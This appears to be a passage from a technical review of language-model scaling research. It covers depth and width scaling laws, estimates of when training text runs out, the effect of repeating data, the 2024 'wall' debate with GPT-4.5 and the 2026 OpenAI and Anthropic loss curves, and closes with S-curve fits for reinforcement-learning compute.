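By the first measure, the share of layers that are effective stays near 70 percent, while their number rises from 20 to 46. The other two measures rise slightly with model size. Versions trained to reason at length have no greater effective depth, so their better reasoning probably comes from writing more steps.

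In the largest model, the idle share is 27 percent by one measure and 5 percent by another. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens measures are unstable, and for one small model the halfway point fell at layer 1. Anyone who claims that half the layers are wasted therefore needs to explain how they counted them.

### Separate terms for width, depth and data

If later layers only repeat earlier work, it is puzzling that deeper models do better at all. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, offered an answer by splitting the size term of the loss formula in two:

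L = L0 + A/m^α + B/l^β + C/D^γ

Here m is width, l is the number of layers, and D is the number of training tokens. A, B and C are constants, so C does not stand for compute. The width term represents the error from squeezing too many concepts into too few numbers, and the depth term represents the error from too few processing steps.

They fitted the formula to losses that other researchers had reconstructed from the Chinchilla experiments. They dropped the 40 runs with the highest losses, most of them from early in training, and kept 203.

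| Axis | Fitted exponent | Fall in that term per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 49% |
| Depth | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 56% |
| Data | 0.30 ± 0.01 | 19% |

The average error of the fit was 0.4 percent of the loss, and it was the same on runs held out at random, though this tests only interpolation. The depth exponent is the least certain because the wider Chinchilla models were also deeper, which makes the two effects hard to separate. When Liu and colleagues did not count the first and last layers, the exponent changed to 1.1 ± 0.2.

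Researchers have considered three explanations for a depth term of this kind. Layers might build increasingly abstract representations, move a representation along a smooth path in small steps, or each estimate much the same correction so that their errors average out.

The angle between a token's residual stream before and after each layer can help show whether a model's layers build up abstractions or spread the same work over more steps. In a 24-layer Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the first and last layers turned the stream by nearly 90 degrees and the middle layers by about 26 degrees each. This held for 99.6 percent of tokens. The few exceptions, usually the first token of a document, stopped changing early. If layers built up abstractions, many easy tokens should have done so too. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer turned the stream less, roughly in inverse proportion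 to depth, as expected if the same work were spread over more layers. Qwen 2.5 and OPT models gave similar results.

The smooth path was also unlikely, because neighbouring layers made changes in largely unrelated directions. Liu and colleagues tested this with small residual networks trained to imitate a 128-layer "teacher". When all the teacher's layers were identical, which makes its path smooth, the students' depth exponent rose from near 1 to 3 during training. When the teacher's layers were independent, the exponent stayed near 1, as in language models.

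Averaging explains an exponent of 1. Suppose each layer estimates the whole correction with its own random error. The average of l independent errors shrinks as 1/√l. Near the best answer, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the depth term shrinks as 1/l. Going from 16 layers to 64 halves the error and cuts the term to a quarter. Each layer resembles its neighbours, and dropping any one of them would raise the loss only slightly.

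This account has two weak points. First, an exponent of 1 also appeared in the smooth case when training was incomplete, and according to the paper, other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. Second, some layers clearly specialise. When Liu and colleagues traced how a model completes a sentence about the Space Needle with "Seattle", one group of layers retrieved facts about the building and a later group picked out the city. They suggest that averaging happens within such groups.

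### The best balance of width and depth

If both exponents are 1, the formula gives a simple test for whether a model has the wrong shape. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, derived it, and it can be reached by comparing two small changes. The part of the loss that depends on size is

A/m + B/l, with N ≈ 12 × m² × l

Widening the model by 1 percent adds about 2 percent to the parameters and reduces the width term by about 1 percent. Adding 1 percent more layers adds 1 percent to the parameters and reduces the depth term by about 1 percent. The same number of extra parameters can therefore reduce the width term by 1 percent or the depth term by 2 percent. The two choices are equally good when the width term is twice the depth term. If the width term is larger than that, the model is too narrow for its depth, and if it is smaller, the model has too few layers.

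Liu and Gore set the exponents to 1 and fitted A = 381 and B = 2.98 to the Chinchilla data. With these values, the best width is about 64 times the number of layers. The next table applies them to a model of width 2,048, and the last two columns compare two ways of doubling its parameter count.

| Layers | Width per layer count | Gain from doubling layers | Gain from widening by 41% |
|---|---|---|---|
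| 12 | 171 | 0.124 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 85 | 0.062 | 0.054 |
| 48 | 43 | 0.031 | 0.054 |
| 96 | 21 | 0.016 | 0.054 |

A developer who only added layers would see the gains halve each time and might mistake a width bottleneck for the end of scaling, even though widening would still bring a gain of 0.054. Comparing the two options would give an early warning, because their gains are already close at 24 layers.

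At the compute-optimal point, any width-to-depth ratio from about 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5 percent over the best ratio, which explains why Kaplan and colleagues thought shape had little effect. The best ratio for the Pythia models was different, about 37, so the exact optimum is uncertain.

The power law and the logarithmic rule of Levine and colleagues give similar results for medium-sized models but diverge for larger ones. The table's right-hand column follows from the ratio of 64.

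| Parameters | Levine and colleagues | Ratio of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 42 layers, width 1,550 | 30 layers, width 1,910 |
| 13 billion | 60 layers, width 4,200 | 64 layers, width 4,110 |
| 175 billion | 80 layers, width 13,500 | 153 layers, width 9,770 |
| 1 trillion | 95 layers, width 30,100 | 273 layers, width 17,500 |

GPT-3 was too deep by one rule and too shallow by the other, but the disagreement makes little difference to the loss at that size. With the Chinchilla constants, GPT-3's width and depth terms are each about 0.031, and changing to 153 layers would lower the loss by less than 0.004. At a trillion parameters, the difference in loss between the two recommended shapes grows to about 0.011, a third of the loss that the formula attributes to size.

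Newer experiments on smaller models partly test the two rules. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two models of about a billion parameters and finds that 36 layers consistently beat 9 wider ones, as both rules predict. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) trades width for depth in standard transformers of 374 and 778 million parameters, using between 16 and 64 layers, and finds that both sizes do best at 24. The ratio of 64 gives 20 layers for the smaller model and 25 for the larger, while Levine and colleagues projected 32 for 350 million parameters and 38 for 760 million. At 64 layers, the loss was higher than at the best depth by 0.076 for the smaller model and 0.035 for the larger. The Chinchilla constants locate the best depth well here, but they give increases of 0.13 and 0.07, about twice those measured. All these models are too small to settle which rule holds at GPT-3's size.

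Liu (2026), in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, claims that the width, depth and training-time terms will not level off above zero at any finite scale. The formula implies this, but data from models of ordinary size cannot rule out the terms leveling off at larger scales. Even if the claim is right, scaling width, depth or training time alone still leads to a plateau set by the others.

### What idle layers forecast

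Image and language models show similar signs of having layers that do little. Removing a single block from a 110-layer residual network had almost no effect, and very large image networks developed long runs of similar layers. Csordás and colleagues cite work that removed half the layers of a language model without lowering its MMLU score much, although it got worse at mathematics.

The image networks trained on CIFAR-10 gained about half a percentage point at best when they went from about a hundred layers to a thousand, and they were already short of data. In the language models, by contrast, the fitted depth term still falls by about half with each doubling of layers. Csordás and colleagues compared 132 open language models and found that deeper ones generally performed better, and that depth still predicted performance after controlling for other measures of scale.

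Layer redundancy is therefore not an early sign of a plateau, because it is present while gains from scaling continue. Hu and colleagues found a similar share of idle layers at every size from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Gains continued well past 1.5 billion.

A larger increase in redundancy does not always bring a larger performance gain. *Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (2026) compares two ways of enlarging a small model with 12 layers of width 768. Widening it to 1,152 raised a score of how well parts of the model could replace one another by 0.040, while deepening it to 18 layers raised the score by 0.003. Deepening also reduced the loss more per added parameter. The paper warns against concluding that depth is better in general.

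Redundancy among layers does give some indication of how much added depth will help. If layers average out one another's errors, each doubling of depth halves a term in the loss that soon becomes small. At GPT-3's 96 layers, doubling the depth would lower the loss by only about 0.016. If layers built on one another instead, Liu argues, the depth term could in the best case fall exponentially. Finding many similar layers is therefore a reason to expect slow gains from depth under the current design and to look for a better one.

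### Attempts to make depth pay

The most direct remedy, Sun and colleagues' LayerNorm Scaling, changes the normalisation they blamed. It divides the normalised values at layer l by √l to slow the growth of the running sum. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) compares LayerNorm Scaling with two methods that add layers during training.

MIDAS and LIDAS both train a four-layer network for a while, insert copies of four existing layers in the middle, and repeat this until the network reaches full depth. MIDAS copies an existing group of four, while LIDAS copies the four layers closest to the centre. The table gives results for models of 1.7 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens. The reasoning column covers simple synthetic tasks.

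| Method | Loss | Maths word problems (%) | Reasoning tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.96 | 13.8 | 34.8 |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 1.97 | 11.0 | 44.4 |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1 | 40.9 |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6 | 47.3 |

Growing the network also made training 29 percent faster, since many of the steps ran on a shallower model. The grown models used their later layers more. On one reasoning task, the ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown ones kept improving up to the last layer. By the measures of Kapl and colleagues, LayerNorm Scaling instead made the model finish its computation in even earlier layers than ordinary training did.

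The loss barely changed in any of these cases. Models that used their late layers more scored higher on some reasoning tests, so a forecast of loss would have missed the benefit. The advantage on word problems was fragile. After further training on mathematical text, LIDAS scored 24.6 percent and the ordinary model 23.3.

Normalisation matters more at extreme depth. *LayerRoPE* (2026) covers models with a fixed width of 128 and between 48 and 512 layers. LayerNorm Scaling did worse beyond 96 layers, even with the learning rate tuned at every depth. Post-LN worked up to 256 layers, got sharply worse at 384 and failed to train at 512. These are training failures, and the paper's own method, applied on top of Pre-LN, had the lowest loss at every depth. But a model with 512 layers of width 128 is four times as deep as it is wide, far from any shape a developer would choose for accuracy. The experiment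 shows that very deep transformers can train, but not that the extra depth is a good use of parameters.

Another approach, the looped transformer, passes the text through the same stack of layers more than once, which adds processing steps without adding parameters. In *Loopback Transformer*, at 374 million parameters, the best looped design was only 0.003 better than a standard transformer at 16 layers but 0.073 better at 64 layers, where the standard model had become too narrow. At 778 million parameters, the advantage at 64 layers was 0.028. The looped model's best depth rose from 24 layers at the smaller size to 48 at the larger, while the standard model's stayed at 24.

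It is less clear whether looping leads models to build on earlier results. Csordás and colleagues trained MoEUT, a transformer that reuses its layers, on arithmetic problems, and it spread its computation over more of its depth than a standard transformer did. When both models were trained only to predict the answers, MoEUT solved 63 percent of unusually long multiplication and division problems, and the standard model solved 48 percent. When they were also trained to predict the questions, MoEUT solved 36 percent and the standard model solved 41 percent.

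A third group of designs changes the residual connection. Attention residuals, for instance, let a layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers instead of receiving only their sum. Liu and Gore expect that if the underlying mechanisms stay the same, attention residuals and looping will not change the exponents in the loss formula but may change the constants, especially B. They do not predict whether B would fall. If a design halved B, choosing the best new shape would lower the size-related loss by about 21 percent. This would be a one-time gain, and the loss would then fall as slowly with further scaling as before.

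A larger gain would require layers that build on one another. Liu estimates that such a model could keep a fixed depth and put all its added parameters into width. Halving the reducible loss would then take 32 times the compute, instead of 64 times under the current scaling laws.

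## Pretraining data and compute in language models, 2022 to 2026

After Chinchilla, developers knew that training text should grow as fast as model size, but the supply of text is limited. From 2022, forecasters tried to predict when it would run out. In late 2024, several news organisations reported that scaling had already stalled. OpenAI and Anthropic published loss curves in November and December 2026 that can be used to partly check both the forecasts and the reports.

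### Forecasts of running out of text

The best-known forecast of when training text will run out is *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2022), by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI. They estimated the year in which the largest training runs would need as much text as the internet holds. They projected demand both by extending the past growth of training sets and by calculating how much text a compute-optimal model would need, given the compute developers were likely to have. They concluded that developers would probably use up high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050.

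Villalobos and colleagues defined high-quality text as a roughly even mix of web pages and edited material such as books and scientific papers, and estimated the stock at about 10 trillion tokens. They revised this estimate in 2024 because of two findings from 2023. Carefully filtered web text trained models as well as edited text or better, which multiplied the usable stock by about five. Models could also train on the same text several times with little harm, which multiplied it by another two to five. The new estimate was about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They now expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the middle estimate.

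The estimated stock of text had grown thirtyfold, but the projected date of running out moved by only a few years. Training sets were growing about 2.4-fold a year, and at that rate a thirtyfold increase takes 3.9 years. Likewise, the tenfold width of the new range of stock estimates shifts the date by less than three years. The date depends more on the growth rate. Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, a twentieth of the estimated stock of 300 trillion. The largest training set would reach that size in about three and a half years at 2.4-fold annual growth, and in more than seven years at 1.5-fold.

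Villalobos and colleagues correctly forecast in 2022 that training would use more text than the 10 trillion tokens they counted as high-quality. Llama 3 used more than that, but progress continued because developers had found more text worth using. The hard part of forecasting when text would become a bottleneck was deciding what counted as usable.

Even a shortage of text would raise the loss only modestly. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, the data term in the predicted loss is about 0.08 at 15 trillion tokens and about 0.04 at 300 trillion. If a developer trained ever larger models on all 300 trillion tokens, the loss would level off about 0.04 above what unlimited text would allow. These figures are rough, because the dataset sizes lie far outside the range of the original fit and a replication attempt found somewhat different constants.

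### What repeating text costs

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured how repeating training data affects performance. They trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens, and varied how much of the text was repeated. For the same compute, training on the same text up to four times gave almost the same loss as training only on new text. Further passes helped less and less, and after about 40 they gave almost no benefit.

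They described this with a formula for effective data, the amount of new text that would be as useful as the repeated text:

D' = U + U × 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and 15.4 is a fitted constant. The last column of the next table combines this with the loss formula, using an exponent of 0.3, to show how much larger the data term is than it would be if all the tokens were new.

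| Passes through the text | Effective data, as a multiple of the unique text | Increase in the data term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 2% |
| 10 | 7.8 | 8% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 34% |
| 100 | 16.4 | 72% |

Repeated training on the available text can substitute for having at most about 16 times as much text. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, four passes over the text postpone the shortage by about a year and a half, and unlimited passes by just over three years.

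In this formula, repeating data can become useless but never harmful, whereas Bryant and Liu's formula has an overfitting term that allows for harm. Harm is a practical concern for developers who filter text very strictly and then have to repeat what is left. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, cite evidence that dozens of passes through a small, clean dataset give worse results than fewer passes through a larger dataset of lower average quality.

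### Better text against better models

Patel and Han wanted to know how much of the progress in pretraining came from better text and how much from better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took an openly published model recipe (including the architecture, optimiser and learning rate schedule) and a public text collection from the same year. They trained models on combinations of these recipes and collections, using up to 10^19 operations per run.

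The study ranked the models by their scores on OLMES, a combination of ten fairly easy benchmarks that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions. Loss on one fixed set of text would not have ranked them fairly, because the models had trained on different kinds of text and a model does better on text like its training data. OLMES scores were noisier than a loss would have been, so the study repeated runs with different random seeds.

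At the largest budget, the newer text improved compute efficiency 12.0-fold, so a model trained on 2025 text could match one trained on 2019 text with a twelfth of the compute. The newer recipes improved efficiency 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding them explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. If they multiply, the combined gain is about 44-fold over six years, or nearly a doubling every year.

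Differences between the two collections explain much of this. OpenWebText, from 2019, holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. Ultra-FineWeb, from 2025, draws on general web scrapes, filtered by a classifier trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

The 12-fold gain probably comes almost entirely from better text rather than more of it. A compute-optimal model trained with 10^19 operations needs about 6 billion tokens, which even OpenWebText could supply without repetition. A forecaster who measures data only in tokens would miss this kind of progress.

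The result may not carry over to the largest models. The budget was about 57,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's, and Patel and Han suspect that text quality matters more for small models, which have little capacity to spare. A large model may do well when trained on all text that is even slightly useful. They add that leading developers now train on up to 100 times as much text per parameter as the compute-optimal rule recommends, to keep their models cheap to run, so they can discard less of it.

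The 3.7-fold figure probably understates the contribution of better models. Patel and Han think the main achievement of model research was making larger amounts of compute usable, because large runs tend to fail when gradients explode or memory runs out. A comparison at a small, fixed compute budget cannot measure that. Residual connections, an earlier example, made hardly any difference at 18 layers, but without them nobody could have made good use of 152.

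If better text drives progress, the limited stock of text becomes a problem again, because filtering the same pages repeatedly must eventually bring smaller gains. Synthetic text, which models write, might extend the stock, and developers use it widely. Patel and Han did not test it, but they have no particular reason to think it fails. They also mention AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could find better mixtures of text by trial and error, which might speed up this kind of progress.

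### The "wall" reports and GPT-4.5

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported disappointing results at Google and Anthropic as well. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early believer in scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on social media that "there is no wall".

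Sutskever's explanation, given at a conference that December, was that compute keeps growing but data does not, because "we have but one internet". This fits poorly with Epoch AI's estimate, published six months earlier, that the largest training sets would not use up public text until around 2028. If Orion disappointed in 2024, a shortage of public text is unlikely to be the reason.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left, estimated that each increase of 0.5 in the version number meant about ten times the pretraining compute. The next table uses scores from OpenAI's announcement to compare GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, OpenAI's usual model at the time, and o3-mini, a far cheaper model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering.

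| Test | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-4.5 (%) | o3-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |

GPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4o on all four tests, and by a wide margin on factual knowledge, so more pretraining still improved results. GPT-4.5 looked like a failure because o3-mini did much better at mathematics and software for a fraction of the price. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5, compared with $2.50 for GPT-4o. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from its API.

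Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected more generally to forecasts that simply extend past gains: "The trendline itself contains no clue that it is about to plateau." The formula of Caballero and colleagues showed that this is correct for a sharp bend.

But the objection is too strong for bottlenecks, which usually develop gradually enough for tests of both model size and data to detect them in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor's point also applies to flat lines, because a flat stretch gives no sign that it is about to end. The reporters who announced a wall in 2024 were extending a trend too.

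### The loss curves of 2026

In 2024, neither side had the losses of successive base models (models after pretraining but before any further training) on the same text, which was the evidence it needed most. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports such losses for 13 OpenAI models on held-out code from the company's own codebase. Pachocki regards pretraining as training a compressor, because a model that predicts text well can also store it in less space. He thinks most other methods harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

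The values in the next table are approximate and come from Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Unnamed recent model | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Pachocki's extrapolation | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

Pachocki does not know what abilities a model in the last row would have.

The improvement was uneven. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that the improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. GPT-4.5 was an exception in the flat period, scoring about as well as the 2026 model GPT-5.5.

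At METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the series. The first falls by 0.022 a year up to February 2026, and the second falls by 0.156 a year after that. Most of the slow decline came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, when loss fell by about 0.08, slightly more than the fitted line falls from late 2022 to early 2026. Loss was nearly level between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, leaving aside GPT-4.5.

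According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now describes the decline since early 2026 as four to ten times as fast as before, depending on the fit. The faster rate is less certain than a single figure suggests, because it is estimated from less than a year of models.

Forecasts depend heavily on which slope the forecaster chooses. Falling from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of Pachocki's range, would take about five months at the fast rate and about three years at the slow one. At the average rate over the four years from GPT-3.5 to late 2026, about 0.06 a year, it would take a little over a year.

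On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published its own loss curve, presented by Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 study of scaling laws. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. Techkoll reports that METR's researchers think this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies measured loss on different text, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared directly.

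### Why OpenAI's loss stayed flat

The simplest explanation, which the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) calls the null hypothesis in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI did not scale up its base models. In gw's account, OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI then had two years of improvements to apply and a large amount of unused compute. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, and five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, so there was time for at least one more increase in scale.

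GPT-4.5 supports this account. It was the only much larger base model of the flat period, and it had a much lower loss than the models around it. Anthropic's curve also supports it, because its loss kept falling. Anthropic had the same internet and broadly similar methods, so it should have met the same limit if text or transformers had reached one in 2024.

A second explanation is that returns to compute declined and better methods restored them in 2026. The published figures do not rule this out, because OpenAI did not publish the compute behind each model. GPT-4.5's larger training run still lowered the loss, but it is unclear whether the loss fell by as much as the old trend would have predicted. A company can also stop scaling because the gains have become too small for the price, and OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4.5 looks like such a decision. In that case, spending would have levelled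 off because reinforcement learning offered cheaper gains, even though more compute would still have improved the models.

The measure could also mislead. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer and GPT-4o a newer one. Loss is an average per token, so if a new tokenizer cuts the same text into fewer tokens, an equally good model will have a higher loss. In an invented example, the old tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and a model has an average loss of 0.91, or 910 in total. If the new tokenizer cuts the file into 950 tokens, an equally good model still has a total of 910, but its average is 0.96. A model that was 5 percent better would appear not to have improved.

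Such an effect could hide some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It could explain the whole flat period only if it had grown with each later model, but the tokenizer changed only once. OpenAI could settle the question with data it already has by dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens.

The test set is small, as OpenAI admits, but random noise is unlikely to have produced the fall in 2026. If the loss on single tokens varies by about 1.5 around its average, a set of 100,000 tokens gives the average to within about 0.005. The true uncertainty is larger because tokens from the same file are related, but it would have to be 30 times larger to match the drop of 0.15 since GPT-4. All the models were also tested on the same code, which removes much of the noise from comparisons between them. Noise could still obscure the small differences within the flat period.

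Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts the shape of the curve for another reason. Recent models train on a larger share of code, so their loss on code could fall without any general improvement. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested a related question on 19 open-weight models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He measured their loss on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. The three losses were closely correlated, and his main result hardly changed when he swapped one for another.

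That result weakens Ord's objection but does not refute it, because OpenAI may have shifted its mixture further towards code than the several companies that made the open models did. Ivanov is unsure how far his findings apply to the leading closed models. OpenAI could answer the objection by publishing the same 13 losses on ordinary prose.

Overall, the evidence favours the first explanation, because it accounts for the flat years, GPT-4.5 and the sudden fall in 2026, and is consistent with Anthropic's steadier curve. The tokenizer may have made the flat period look somewhat flatter than it was.

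### Loss against compute

Soon after the figures appeared, Raschka asked for the same chart plotted against training compute instead of date. A chart by date doesn't separate how quickly a company increases its training compute from how much its models improve as a result.

| Year | Loss | Relative compute, company A | Relative compute, company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.91 | 1 | 1 |
| 2024 | 0.91 | 1 | 5 |
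| 2025 | 0.91 | 1 | 25 |
| 2026 | 0.76 | 40 | 125 |

Both companies would publish the same curve by date. At company A, scaling with compute never saturated. Forty times the compute lowered the loss by 17 percent, as the exponent of 0.05 from Kaplan's 2020 study predicts. At company B, 25 times the compute brought no improvement over two years, and then a fivefold increase brought a large gain. That would be a real plateau, which some change in the training text or model design then removed.

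The same exponent allows a rough check of whether OpenAI's history could match company A's. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 through compute alone would take about 37 times as much compute. OpenAI's text and methods also improved in those years. If efficiency rose as fast as in Patel and Han's experiments, nearly twofold a year, three years of gains would account for a factor of 6 to 7, leaving a five- to sixfold increase in actual compute. A company that had not scaled up its base models for two years could plausibly make that increase in one step. The estimate is crude because the exponent comes from web text and small models, and the efficiency gain comes from easy benchmarks.

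Even a chart against compute would not show how much of the improvement came from scale, because each OpenAI model used newer text and a newer design than the last. To separate these effects, OpenAI would have to train smaller models with the GPT-4 recipe and with the newest one, and compare the two curves at equal compute. Developers routinely run such tests before a large run, so OpenAI probably has much of this data.

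### The remaining case for limits

Fast progress returned in 2026, but it may not last. If gw is right, OpenAI caught up on two years of delayed work, which it can do only once. After that, each further gain would require the full increase in compute that the power law implies. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and lowering it by another 11 percent takes a hundred times the original compute. Mowshowitz instead thinks the figures should raise confidence that progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating. One year of data is not enough to tell which view is right, but the next two or three base models should be, because progress would slow again if OpenAI was only catching up.

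Epoch AI expected developers to use up public text sometime between 2026 and 2032. That period has only just begun, so falling loss in 2026 is not evidence against the forecast. Synthetic text may extend the supply, but outsiders have little evidence on how well it works at the scale of the largest models.

Sceptics can also point out that two broad capability indexes, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no bend at the time when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster, as Techkoll reports. In a research note, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that progress in this skill had raised scores while the loss barely moved. The suggestion that earlier gains did not come from lower loss is consistent with Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, which finds that progress sped up on three of four capability measures around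 the arrival of reasoning models. The clearest case is GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Reinforcement learning accounted for much of that difference, which is one of the objections to proposals that companies should agree on limits to loss.

The missing bend weakens the claim that a lower loss quickly produces a more capable model. It is not evidence of saturation in pretraining, which is measured by the loss itself. The two indexes may also take time to respond, since a company has to train a new base model further before it can use all of the model's abilities.

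The floor is the largest unknown, though it must be above zero on OpenAI's code, as on other text. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would be almost half of what scaling could still gain on this test after GPT-4 if the floor were 0.60, but about a fifth if it were 0.20. Fits to 13 models of different designs cannot distinguish these cases, because locating a floor requires a long and precise series even when the models share one design.

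## Reinforcement learning and test-time compute, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but its models became much more capable. Mowshowitz attributes almost all of that progress to post-training and the shift to models that reason at length. These methods use compute after pretraining, and their gains also plateau. Researchers began trying to forecast those plateaus in 2025.

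### Spending compute after pretraining

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model is trained on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions with a known result or code that must pass tests. The model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the better-than-average answers more likely. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, and the checker gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The average score is −0.5. Each answer's weight is its score minus this average, so right answers get +1.5 and wrong ones −0.5. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. With more training, a fixed set of problems splits into those the model always solves and those it never solves, which is one reason to expect a plateau.

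Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question. A developer can increase it by letting the model write a long chain of reasoning first, or by having the model try several times and taking the most common answer.

Neither reinforcement learning (RL) nor test-time compute lowers the pretraining loss. OpenAI measures that loss on the base model, before RL begins, and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports the company's view that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce perplexity. The figures in the next table come from Kaplan's post on Anthropic's loss curve, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

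| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The index appears to use the same scale as Epoch AI's, which combines many benchmarks and puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss changed by 0.002. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had similar losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. The figures don't show how much of the gain came from RL and how much from longer reasoning, because o1 and o3 used both.

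The gains may be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before, but the three measures that showed this rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. The fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for that measure, so it could have missed a modest change.

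### An S-shaped curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to do for RL what earlier scaling laws had done for pretraining. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that practised on about 52,000 maths problems. Every 100 training steps, the model answered 1,000 held-out problems 16 times each, and the researchers recorded the share of right answers, or pass rate. They fitted it with this formula:

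R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of RL, R0 is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. On a logarithmic compute axis, the curve is S-shaped and levels off at A.

To estimate the ceiling A, Khatri and colleagues tried values from 0.45 to 0.80 in steps of 0.005, paired each with 100 values of Cmid, and fitted B for every pair. They kept the fit with the smallest squared error. They usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the problems, because the pass rate rises almost in a straight line there. Three repeats of one run gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other, so they treated differences below 0.02 as noise.

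Their main test was a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. An S-curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours put the ceiling on the pass rate at 0.645, and one fitted to the whole run put it at 0.655. A power law with a ceiling, fitted to the same first half, gave 1.0, or 0.74 when they left out the first 5,000 hours. It gave the right value only when fitted to the late part of the run. In other runs, they fitted the S-curve to the first 8,000 hours and predicted the pass rate up to 16,000. For Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, they fitted the first 16,000 hours and predicted up to 45,000. The forecasts followed the measured points closely.

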